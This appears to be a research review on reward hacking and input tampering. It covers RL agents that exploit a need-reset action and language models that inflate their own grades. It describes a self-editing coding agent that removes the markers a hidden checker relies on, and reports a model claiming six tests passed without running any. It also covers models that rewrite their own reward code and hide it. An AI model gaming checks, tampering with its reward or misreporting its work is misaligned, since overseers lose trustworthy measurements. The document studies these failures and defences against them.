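Metoyer's own experiments use agents that learn by trial and error with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. In the main task, DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earns a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, and less the longer it takes. An untrained agent rarely gets there, so designers often add smaller rewards for useful actions along the way.

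Metoyer modelled such a reward on hunger. The agent has three needs, to explore, to grasp and to open, and each is a number between 0 and 1. All start at 0.5 and grow a little at every step. Seeing a new view reduces the need to explore by 0.1. Picking something up removes the need to grasp, and opening or closing a door removes the need to open. The agent's total drive is

D = (explore)² + (grasp)² + (open)²,

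and at each step the agent earns the amount by which D falls, or loses the amount by which it rises.

This extra reward works well on its own. Agents learned DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone, and in all 20 when they also had slowly growing needs.

Metoyer then let the agents satisfy the needs directly by making an action that normally does nothing set all three needs to zero. Since D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, using this reset on the first step earned 0.75. Agents learned DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the reset and 71 of 80 without it. The 80 runs covered two growth rates and two versions of the training method, and the reset led to far fewer successful runs in every combination. In a second task, KeyCorridor, where the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a ball, agents succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it.

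The reset changes an internal signal rather than a camera, but it still counts as input tampering in the sense of Everitt and colleagues because it alters the reward function's input. The agent's view of the grid stays accurate. The diamond robot's view would also stay accurate if it covered only the evaluator's separate camera.

### The most that resetting can earn

The obvious explanation would be that the agents found something more profitable than the task. Metoyer proves that they didn't. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards from the needs add up to

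(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

Every term in the middle cancels. D can't be negative, so the total is at most D₀, or 0.75, whatever the agent does.

Pressing the reset repeatedly doesn't help, because the needs have to grow again between presses and the agent loses reward as they grow. If each need grows by 1/160 per step, it reaches 0.1 after 16 steps. D has then risen from 0 to 0.03, so the agent has lost 0.03 in reward, and the next press restores the same 0.03. If later rewards count for less, as they did in training, the agent ends with a slight net loss.

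An agent that never finishes the task therefore earns at most 0.75. To find out what a successful agent could earn, Metoyer calculated the value of various routes to the goal in 200 random layouts of each task. With the reset available, the best of these routes used it once or twice and earned at least 1.46 on every layout, even with later rewards discounted. In a smaller, simplified grid where Metoyer could calculate the best policy exactly, resetting added only 0.012 or 0.048 to the value of the honest route, depending on how fast the needs grew.

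Metoyer made the calculations for the 200 layouts after the training runs. The calculations assume the agent sees the whole grid, while the trained agents saw only a 7 × 7 patch, so the best policy for a trained agent could be somewhat different. But agents with the same limited view learned the task easily when they had no reset.

### How the agents failed

The agents in the DoorKey runs with a reset earned a total reward of about 0.7, less than half of what the best routes would have earned. They picked up the key in 73 to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17%, and they usually wandered until time was nearly up.

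The agents didn't press the reset constantly either. They used it on 6 to 27% of steps, depending on the settings, while an agent choosing randomly among the seven actions would use it on 14%. Their choices stayed almost random to the end of training. Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task, which is more cautious than saying it learned to tamper.

Metoyer suggests a cause but hasn't tested it. An agent acting at random in a full-length episode presses the reset about 91 times. This keeps its needs low, so it probably collects most of the 0.75 before it has learned anything. After that, it can mainly learn from the needs when to press, and the frequent small rewards for pressing may drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training logs fit this account. The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs, usually early in training. It later failed in 77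 of these, and only 7 of those 77 agents had begun to learn the task before their success declined. Most of the agents never learned the task, so they can't have abandoned it for the reset.

This is a problem for safety arguments based on incentives. Causal influence diagrams and Hibbard's threshold for using the delusion box both describe what an optimal agent has reason to do. An optimal agent in DoorKey would tamper briefly and then do its job, which a designer might accept, but the agents that PPO produced did almost nothing useful. By the same reasoning, it may not be enough for the diamond robot's designers to ensure that fetching diamonds yields more reward than putting a photo on the lens. If the robot comes across the photo early in training, it might never learn to fetch diamonds.

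### Charging for each reset

Metoyer also tried penalizing the agent for every press. The table shows the results for slowly growing needs in DoorKey. The last column is the success rate averaged over all of training, so it is higher when agents learn sooner.

| Cost per press | Runs that learned the task | Typical share of steps spent pressing | Average success during training |
|---|---|---|---|
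| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 0.82 |
| No reset action | 20 of 20 | – | 0.90 |

In the simplified grid, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. With a penalty of 0.1, about nine times that, agents learned the task, although they took longer than they did without a reset. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed at this penalty. No runs used penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the smallest penalty that works is unknown.

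A designer can penalize tampering only if something detects it. Detection is easy when the agent tampers by pressing a button that has one known effect. In REALab, agents penalized for detected tampering learned only to evade the detector.

Another option is to look for a less vulnerable reward. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used 1,560 training runs to search automatically for rewards, built from four needs, that helped agents learn two tasks. The reward chosen by the main search method also helped on a third task not used in the search. But when new agents trained on DoorKey with this reward and a free reset, their average success during training was 0.14, against 0.83 without the reset. With the reset, they did worse than agents with no extra reward. The reset didn't exist during the search, so the search couldn't screen out rewards vulnerable to it.

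Both studies use one learning algorithm with nearly the same settings throughout. Metoyer notes that the most important untested setting is the one that encourages random exploration, since the failed agents behaved almost at random. The collapse is very consistent across runs, but a different algorithm might avoid it.

### Language models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly have language models judge their own answers during training, which gives a model some control over its own reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests what happens when that control is complete. The experiment trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories in one sentence. It compared three conditions:

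- Control: an outside score for the answer set the reward.
- Honest: the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the outside score still set the reward.
- Selfgrade: the model's own grade was the reward.

In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's grades for its own summaries soon averaged about 0.95, nearly full marks, while the outside score stayed at about 0.05. The outside score was about 0.20 in the Control condition, so the model wrote worse summaries when it graded itself.

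Some of this gap was ordinary overconfidence. On summaries, self-assigned grades exceeded outside scores by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition. They were still about 0.55 too high in the Honest condition, where inflated grades earned no reward, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the gap. The 0.55 may still overstate the models' overconfidence, because the outside score measured overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary in different words would have scored badly. On film reviews, where an answer is clearly right or wrong, grades in the Selfgrade condition were only about 0.20 too high.

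The grades rose as expected, since training rewarded high grades directly and the model only had to write a bigger number. Performance on the tasks is more informative. Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks, but Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. An agent can evidently corrupt its reward and keep working, as the best policy in DoorKey does.

The Honest condition ignored the model's grades, which removed the immediate incentive to inflate them. According to the paper, this might not be enough for a more capable model. If such a model understood that its grades could affect whether people trust or deploy it, it could have a reason to inflate them even if they never affected its reward.

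### Buckets, rugs and failing sensors

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the 2017 grid worlds into text and tested four language models on them. The prompts contained the grid and the available actions but didn't explain the goal. In the tomato garden, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 for tomatoes that looked watered but only 3.4 for tomatoes it had actually watered. GPT-4.1-mini and a reasoning version of Qwen3 also scored much higher for apparent watering than for real watering. The standard version of Qwen3 scored 5.0 on both measures, which suggests that it stayed off the bucket. The best possible score for real watering is about 15, and all four models scored well below that.

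These scores don't show that the models meant to deceive themselves. In another grid world, the reasoning version of Qwen3 walked into a tile that could shut it down, because it mistook the tile for an item to collect. A model could step onto a bucket through a similar mistake. Çağatan and Zhao also trained some smaller models by reinforcement learning, but not in the garden, so their experiments don't show whether training would lead a language model to step onto the bucket.

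In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) trained standard agents in the garden, in three other grid worlds and on three simulated robots. Two of the robots received a large bonus in situations that might make a real sensor fail. A walking robot got it for hitting the ground hard while moving forward, and a running robot got it for dipping its front end at speed. The agents learned to exploit the false rewards instead of doing what the designers intended.

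Opryshko and colleagues then added a safeguard that applies the idea of judging every change by present values. When an agent gets a surprising reward, the program briefly trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without it. It scores both copies by what the agent values now, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. Agents with this safeguard did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. A cruder rule, which discarded every experience with a surprising reward, did worse because it also threw out useful lessons, just as a ban on all sensor changes would rule out useful changes.

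In the tomato garden, however, the safeguard worked only because the researchers supplied a model of the world that tracked the real tomatoes. With a model that tracked how the tomatoes looked through the bucket, the program couldn't distinguish watering from the illusion of watering. This supports the argument for giving agents goals about the world, but it leaves out the hardest step, which is learning such a model from readings that the agent can corrupt. The safeguard also needs some initial experience without false rewards. In the test without that experience, the agent did no better than an ordinary one.

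Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a room of 25 tiles with four patches of dirt and a bin. A sensor counts the tiles that don't look dirty. The robot can raise the count by carrying dirt to the bin or by covering it with a rug. A robot trained on this count scored 23 out of a possible 24 without delivering any dirt to the bin. The untouched room already scores 20, so the robot raised the score by only 3.

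Osei trained another robot with examples of honest cleaning and a penalty for using rugs or for still carrying dirt at the end. The sensor also gave this robot a score of 23, but it used no rugs and put two of the four patches in the bin. The penalty worked because Osei knew every way to cheat in this room and could penalize each one. Osei tested only one layout, so the results don't show whether the honest behaviour would carry over to another room.

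### Corrupted readings and badly written rewards

An agent can get undeserved reward by corrupting the readings that its reward depends on, or by leaving them alone and exploiting a badly written reward function. Majha and colleagues treat these as separate problems because they need different solutions. Protecting the sensors doesn't fix a bad reward function, and even a perfect reward function fails if the agent feeds it false readings.

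The boat race from the text grid worlds is a clear case of a bad reward. The agent is supposed to complete laps, but it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one arrow and back again. Its readings were accurate, so a better sensor wouldn't have helped. The smaller models that Çağatan and Zhao trained on this race settled on the same loop and earned about 22, although full laps would have earned about 50. The learners in DoorKey also got stuck on behaviour that earned less than doing the task.

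DoorKey contains both problems. Without a reset, some agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again because each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. Metoyer calls this farming, and it explains all nine failures in the 80 runs without a reset. The farming agents did pick up the key each time, and the reward function correctly registered it. The reset is different because it makes the needs read zero when nothing has satisfied them.

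Osei's rug is harder to classify. Osei describes the case as an agent gaming its reward, and the sensor works as designed. But once a rug covers a tile, the reading for that tile no longer depends on whether there is dirt underneath. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, this is input tampering, as is putting a photo in front of a lens.

Models trained to corrupt what an evaluator reads may also go on to change their own reward function. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. In one, a model could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The researchers then gave the models access to a copy of their own reward code, a situation they had not been trained on. The models rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those they also tried to hide it.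 A model without the earlier training never rewrote it in 100,000 trials. The behaviour was rare, and the researchers had designed the training tasks to encourage cheating.

### What small environments leave out

In most of these experiments, the agent can very easily find a way to corrupt its input. The reset is one of seven actions, and a self-grading model has to write a grade on every turn. The diamond robot would have to find a photo, carry it to the camera and tape it up before it got any reward. The failure rates from DoorKey are therefore weak evidence of how often a physical robot would corrupt its camera. A real robot also has far more ways to interfere with its readings than an agent in a grid world, and its designers won't know all of them.

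In the main Camera Dropbox experiments in *MONA*, a program calculated the agent's policy instead of training it by trial and error. This can show what an agent with a given planning horizon would do, but not whether a learner would discover that behaviour. The anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected often come from larger and more realistic systems, but people remember and report surprising behaviour, so a collection of anecdotes can't show how common the behaviour is.

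None of these environments includes a worthwhile change, which is the more serious gap for deciding when to let an agent change its sensors. The agents can put on a bucket or reset a need, but they can't wipe a lens or install a better camera. The experiments test whether agents will spoil good inputs, but not whether they can recognise an improvement, so an agent that always avoided the bucket might still install the alarm filter.

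## Whether better scores show that a self-improving agent sees better

The agents in those small environments could spoil their readings but couldn't improve them. Language-model agents that rewrite their own harness can do both. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing the harness also changes what the agent in effect observes. A new file viewer changes how much of a file the model reads. A new memory system changes which past results it sees again, and a new logging routine changes the records that people and programs use to judge it. Most of these systems use a score to decide which changes to keep.

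### An agent that edits its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. The system tests each change, whereas Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine requires a proof before making one. It starts with one simple agent that can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. At each step, a fixed program picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code to make a new agent. The program then tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The program is more likely to pick agents that have higher scores and have produced fewer new agents.

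After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of repair tasks from open-source Python projects. The starting agent had solved 20%. Some of the gains came from changes that let the agent view a chosen range of lines instead of a whole file, and replace one passage without rewriting the rest.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the agent under conditions that weren't used to select it. With a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, it solved 28.9%, compared with 14.2%. An agent that had only learned the quirks of SWE-bench would probably not have doubled its score on Polyglot. But these tests measure all the changes together, so they can't show how much the new file viewer contributed.

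### How systems decide which changes to keep

Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, survey robots controlled by general-purpose models. Their standard for accepting a change is

J(x′) ≥ J(x),

where x is some part of the agent, x′ is the changed version, and J is the agent's success rate on later tasks that it didn't use to form the change.

Many systems use a weaker test. Dong and colleagues compare 29 systems that change their own memory, tools or control code. Eight keep every change, and four require only that the new code runs. The other 17 check the results of a change. For example, seven require a better score on a set of development tasks, and three require the change to fix the failure that prompted it.

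Testing changes before accepting them helps. In one surveyed study, the system for proposing changes stayed the same and only the rule for accepting them varied. Success on unseen tasks rose when a new version had to beat the current one, but not when every change was accepted.

But if an agent's changes affect how the evaluator sees the results, the score can fall when the agent's perception improves and rise when it gets worse. Suppose the diamond robot has a diamond in view on 60 steps out of 100 and only a glass stopper on another 10. Its dusty lens blurs the stoppers enough that the scoring program counts them as diamonds, and the robot scores 70. Wiping the lens lowers the score to 60, while taping up the photo raises it to 100. A rule that keeps any change that raises the score would therefore accept the photo and reject the clean lens.

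People used to catch such mistakes by hand. According to Ren and colleagues, EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, depended on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. In newer systems, an automatic score often does this job. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) warns that self-improvement can go in the wrong direction if the feedback is unreliable or the criteria differ from the real objective.

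### Stopping an agent from inventing tool results

This happened when Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model had a very long history to read, it sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without calling the tool. In one log, it reported that six software tests had passed, although it had run none of them. The effect resembles that of a delusion box, because the model's own text replaces a reading from the computer.

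To detect invented tool use, the agent's code added markers to its record whenever it really used a tool. A model that imitated a tool call would copy the markers too, so a checking program searched for them in the model's own text. Each agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks and could score up to 2 on each. It earned up to 1 for not inventing tool use, and only if it had invented none could it earn the rest by using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

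Zhang and colleagues told the agents not to change the markers. They also hid the checking program, because agents that could see it gamed the score more often.

In a run of 150 steps, Agent 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls, which made invented calls easier to detect. They then tried several remedies, including one that deleted a tool result from the text if no tool had been called.

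Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes, without solving the problem. It had removed the markers that the checking program looked for, so the program would find nothing even if the model was still inventing results.

Anyone selecting by score alone would choose agent 114. With only three tasks, the gap between the agents could come from one task, since full marks on two and half marks on the third would average 1.67. But more tasks would not have helped, because removing the markers defeats the checker on every task.

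The two changes would be hard to tell apart in a quick review because both alter the logging and delete something. Agent 114's edit even looks like routine tidying. According to a comment in the code, it uses a structured format instead of text markers. The new record still contains each tool's name, input and result. By Blackwell's standard, the record of real tool calls was as informative as before, but the checking program couldn't use it.

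Agent 114 left the checking program alone but changed the information the program received, which is input tampering. Nobody knows whether the agent meant to cheat. It couldn't see the checker and may have preferred the new format. Either way, a high score would make it more likely to be selected as a parent.

Agent 96's remedy is also somewhat suspect, because deleting an invented tool result also deletes any markers copied into it. The score could therefore rise even if the deletion came too late to stop the model from relying on the result. The deletion is an upgrade if it happens in time and the code decides what to delete by whether a tool call really took place. An engineer could test this by planting real and invented results and checking which the code removes. The same test would reveal the problem with agent 114, because the checker would miss the invented results.

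The agents could not see the checker, but they could edit the file containing the code that wrote the markers. Moving that code somewhere they could not edit it would have prevented this particular trick.

### Agents that build their own performance records

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent can also rewrite the part of itself that proposes changes. The agents practised predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and designing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot.

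The agents built tools for observing their own progress. A performance tracker stored the score of every version and compared the average of the latest five scores with the average of the five before. Another tool was a memory for conclusions and plans. One entry records that version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers, at 63%, but was too harsh. A later entry records that accuracy had dropped to 52% because a correction went too far, and that the agent was now accepting 94% of papers. The next version tightened the criteria again.

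The agents did well on tasks that weren't used to develop them. The best paper-reviewing agents reached a median accuracy of 71%, compared with 63% for an existing system. The starting agent had scored 0, but only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. In the robot task, the agents practised designing rewards for walking forward and were then tested on designing rewards for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The median score rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

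A transfer experiment provides more direct evidence about the agents' ability to improve themselves. The researchers froze the part that proposes changes and had it develop agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 steps, the test score rose by 0.62. The original proposing part produced no gain, and transferring only the part that performs tasks raised the score by 0.10. *Hyperagents* attributes the success to features such as the tracker and memory. This is plausible, but the researchers transferred the whole proposing part, so the experiment can't isolate the tracker's effect.

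The agents could write whatever records they liked, but they couldn't change the official evaluation or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. An agent whose tracker left out bad results would misjudge its own progress without raising its official score. Like a diamond robot that can't reach its scoring camera, the agent therefore has good reason to keep accurate records. This protection is incomplete because the agents could still find ways to game the training tasks. The researchers see letting agents modify the evaluation process as a promising direction for future work, but doing so would remove the protection.

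An accurate record can also fail to help the agent that reads it. Dong and colleagues describe a system in which a strong agent writes a playbook for a weaker one. The weaker agent did worse with the first version than it had with no playbook. The playbook clearly helped after the strong agent revised it using results from the weaker agent's own attempts.

### Right answers from the wrong part of the picture

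In *VISIONSI*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask whether self-improving agents that answer questions about pictures learn to see better or only to answer better. The questions cover road scenes, robot handling, aerial and satellite images, computer-generated objects and phone screens. For each question, the agent gives an answer and draws up to three boxes around the parts of the picture that support it.

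People had marked the relevant parts in advance, but the agents never saw these marks. The researchers measure how closely an agent's boxes match the marks by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. The result is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

The main test used GEPA, a method that rewrites an agent's instructions based on its past attempts and selects versions by how many questions they answer correctly. Averaged over three models, GEPA raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. When the pictures were blurred, both the original and improved agents did worse, but the improved agents were still 3.8 points ahead. About half of the gain therefore didn't depend on seeing the picture clearly. With the smallest model, the gain barely changed, from 7.2 points on sharp pictures to 7.1 under the strongest blur.

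One question asks what an articulated bus is made of. Both the original agent and the improved one correctly answer "metal". The original agent draws its box around the bus, with an overlap of 0.53, but the improved agent draws its box around a bicycle next to the bus, with an overlap of 0.

Once the blur passes a low level, the original agent starts to answer "rubber" or "plastic", but the improved agent answers "metal" however blurred the picture is. GEPA had written "metal" into the instructions as an example answer for questions about materials. The improved agent is right here, but like the diamond robot's taped picture, its answer would probably stay the same if the bus were made of something else.

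Jin and colleagues call it evidence drift when the system keeps a change that makes the answers more accurate but the boxes less accurate. They compared the agents before and after improvement in 20 combinations of model and subject. With GEPA, overlap fell in 11 of the 20, and accuracy rose in seven of those. With the Hyperagents method, overlap also fell in 11, and accuracy rose in six of those. On the aerial and satellite images, GEPA raised accuracy by 2.1 points and lowered overlap by 7.6.

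The test questions used pictures that the agents had not seen while improving. Testing on new examples is the usual protection against overfitting, but it didn't reveal the problem here because the shortcut worked on the new examples too. Exposing the shortcut required a different kind of measurement.

A gain under blur isn't necessarily a fault, because knowing that buses are usually made of metal is useful and a blurred picture still contains some information. The boxes are also only the agent's report of its evidence. An agent might look at the bus, answer correctly and then draw the box in the wrong place, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

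In some versions of the agent, however, the boxes affect what the model sees. The agent chooses its boxes, then crops those regions and examines them alongside the whole picture before it answers. If it draws a box around the bicycle, it gets a close-up of the bicycle, so evidence drift worsens both its perception and its report.

### Giving credit for looking in the right place

The proposed remedy, VisionSI, gives an agent credit for its boxes as well as its answers. It blurs parts of a picture to find out which ones matter, rather than using regions that people marked.

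For each training question, the model receives the correct answer and marks a reference region, M, as showing why that answer is correct. VisionSI then measures the model's confidence that the picture supports the answer as ℓ, the logarithm of the odds that the model outputs "yes" when asked whether the picture does. VisionSI calculates ℓ for the original picture, a fully blurred version, and a version with only M blurred.

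The first quantity is how much the answer depends on the picture:

r = ℓ(original) − ℓ(all blurred),

or 0 if this is negative. The second is how much of that dependence M accounts for:

m = (ℓ(original) − ℓ(only M blurred)) / r,

limited to the range from 0 to 1, and set to 0 if r is 0. Together they give the reference region a weight,

w = tanh(r/τ) · m,

where τ is the median of the positive values of r in the training set. The function tanh converts any positive number into one between 0 and 1. The weight is therefore low if the answer hardly depends on the picture, or if M isn't the part that matters.

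The agent's score for the question is

(A + w · overlap) / 2,

where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the overlap is between the agent's boxes and M.

Suppose M is the bus and τ is 2. Suppose also that ℓ is 3 for the original picture, 1 when everything is blurred, and 1.4 when only the bus is blurred. Then r = 2, m = 1.6/2 = 0.8, and w = 0.76 × 0.8 = 0.61. The original agent's box overlaps the bus by 0.53, so the agent scores (1 + 0.61 × 0.53)/2 = 0.66. The agent that points at the bicycle scores 0.50, though the two would tie if only the answers counted.

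A correct answer with a useless box always scores 0.5, while a wrong answer with a perfect box scores less, because w is below 1. An agent therefore can't make up for a wrong answer with a good box on the same question, but it can with better boxes on other questions. At w = 0.61, changing a useless box into a perfect one adds about 0.3, so two such improvements outweigh the loss of one correct answer.

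The researchers added VisionSI to GEPA and to Hyperagents and averaged the results over four models and all five subjects.

| Method | Accuracy | Overlap with the marked regions |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 58.7% | 36.4% |
| GEPA with VisionSI | 67.0% | 47.2% |
| Hyperagents | 56.0% | 38.8% |
| Hyperagents with VisionSI | 68.3% | 47.1% |

VisionSI improved both measures in 31 of 40 comparisons, but it sometimes lowered accuracy. With one model and GEPA, accuracy on road scenes fell from 61.0% to 52.9%.

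Crediting the boxes produced only part of the gain. VisionSI also sorts the training questions into groups that need similar evidence, so the agent can write specific instructions for each group, such as to look for the drawer. The researchers tested the two parts separately on the robot questions, using the smallest model and GEPA. Without credit for boxes, accuracy fell only from 34.8% to 32.4%, but overlap fell from 37.3% to 16.6%, so the credit would have seemed unimportant if they had measured only accuracy.

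Two further results suggest that the agents used the pictures more. VisionSI raised the average overlap for GEPA from 42.0% to 54.3% on questions that agents answered correctly both with and without it. On the robot questions, blurring the pictures lowered the accuracy of the VisionSI agents by 4.9 points more than that of the GEPA agents, and by 10.2 points more than that of the Hyperagents agents.

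The method can give a good reference region a low weight, because blurring that region changes little if the picture contains the same evidence elsewhere. The reference regions also come from the same model that the agent uses, so they may omit evidence that the agent misses too. Jin and colleagues compared the finished agents but did not measure how often individual changes cause evidence drift. They instruct anyone who adds VisionSI to a self-improving agent to keep the credit calculation outside the part the agent can edit. Otherwise the agent could set every weight in its own favor, much as agent 114 removed the markers.

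### Agents that rebuild their own data

Some agents go further and rebuild the simulations that produce their training data. The best-documented cases come from robotics, where an agent can compare its simulation with what happens to a real robot. Dong and colleagues describe several of these cases.

In SimEX, a coding agent corrects a simulator after each physical trial until the simulator reproduces what the robot did. The agent then uses the corrected simulator to screen possible repairs before the next trial. Agentic RSR rebuilds a workspace in simulation from a video, and an agent refines the scene until a separate program finds that its depth and colours are close enough to real views. A coding agent then develops the robot's control program in that scene, and the control program succeeds about as often on the real robot as in the simulation.

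That match is good evidence of an upgrade, because the agent can't make the real robot succeed by editing the simulation. It is also stronger evidence than the check on depth and colours, because, as Dong and colleagues note, a reconstructed room can look right and behave wrongly. In one set of clinic rooms rebuilt from photographs, moving a device slightly could change whether a robot arm reached the device's screen.

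Another system, F4R, simulates situations in which the real robot failed. It keeps a simulation only if the robot's current control program also fails in it, since otherwise the robot would have nothing to learn from it. A rule that kept only changes that raised the score would discard these simulations. When an agent changes its own tests, a lower score can be a sign that the tests have become more realistic.

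Agents can also filter their own training data. Robo-COP selects the parts of past attempts that went well, including the successful parts of failed tasks, and trains the robot's control program on them. It keeps the retrained program only if performance doesn't get worse. That check is important because, according to Dong and colleagues, models often report unfinished tasks as finished. An agent that trusted such reports would train on failures labelled as successes.

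These systems could still test their changes more strictly. None of the surveyed systems decides whether to keep a rebuilt simulation by checking if the robot then does better on real tasks, which is the result that matters most.

The survey counts sensors as part of a robot's body. Some agents have proposed new bodies, including legged, wheeled and soft robots, and tools for robots to hold, but the survey describes no agent that designs its own sensors. The work on bodies shows that a design can pass a simple check and still fail at its task. In one project, 96.2% of the proposed robots passed a feasibility check, but only 26.7% could do their task after training.

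### Checks that separate upgrades from tampering

A held-out measurement is one that the agent doesn't use while changing itself. It works best if it differs in kind from the score that guided the changes. Testing on new pictures didn't expose GEPA's shortcuts, but comparing the boxes with the marked regions did. The Darwin Gödel Machine's file viewer and other tools passed a harder test, with a different model and a different benchmark. For the diamond robot, someone could count the diamonds in the store room by hand. The count would expose the taped picture and, if the room contains glass stoppers, the infrared camera's mistakes. It would also show that a robot was right to wipe its lens, even though its score then fell.

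An intervention deliberately changes the input to see whether the output follows. Blurring the pictures showed that the answer "metal" no longer depended on the bus. This method is similar to the normal-reason test but rougher and more practical, since it checks whether a reading still depends on the right thing without explaining the model's calculations. The designers of the diamond robot could add a diamond to a shelf, take it away and then put a glass stopper in its place. After lens cleaning, the readings should follow all three changes. With a taped picture, the readings would follow none of them, and with the infrared camera, they would not distinguish the diamond from the stopper.

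Both kinds of check fail if the agent can change what they measure. Agent 114 showed that hiding a check isn't enough. An agent must also be unable to edit the records the check uses, as with L3M's protected message logs. MEMENTO, another system in the survey by Dong and colleagues, instead evolves the evaluator that scores its candidate programs. Such a system needs a separate, fixed measurement to show whether the programs have improved or the evaluator has become less strict.

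The alarm filter would pass most of these tests. The robot's score stays the same, a count of the diamonds in the room matches the pictures, and the readings change correctly whenever someone adds or removes a diamond. The designers could catch it only by trying each new filter on a camera they had made fail on purpose and checking whether the stripes still reach the log.
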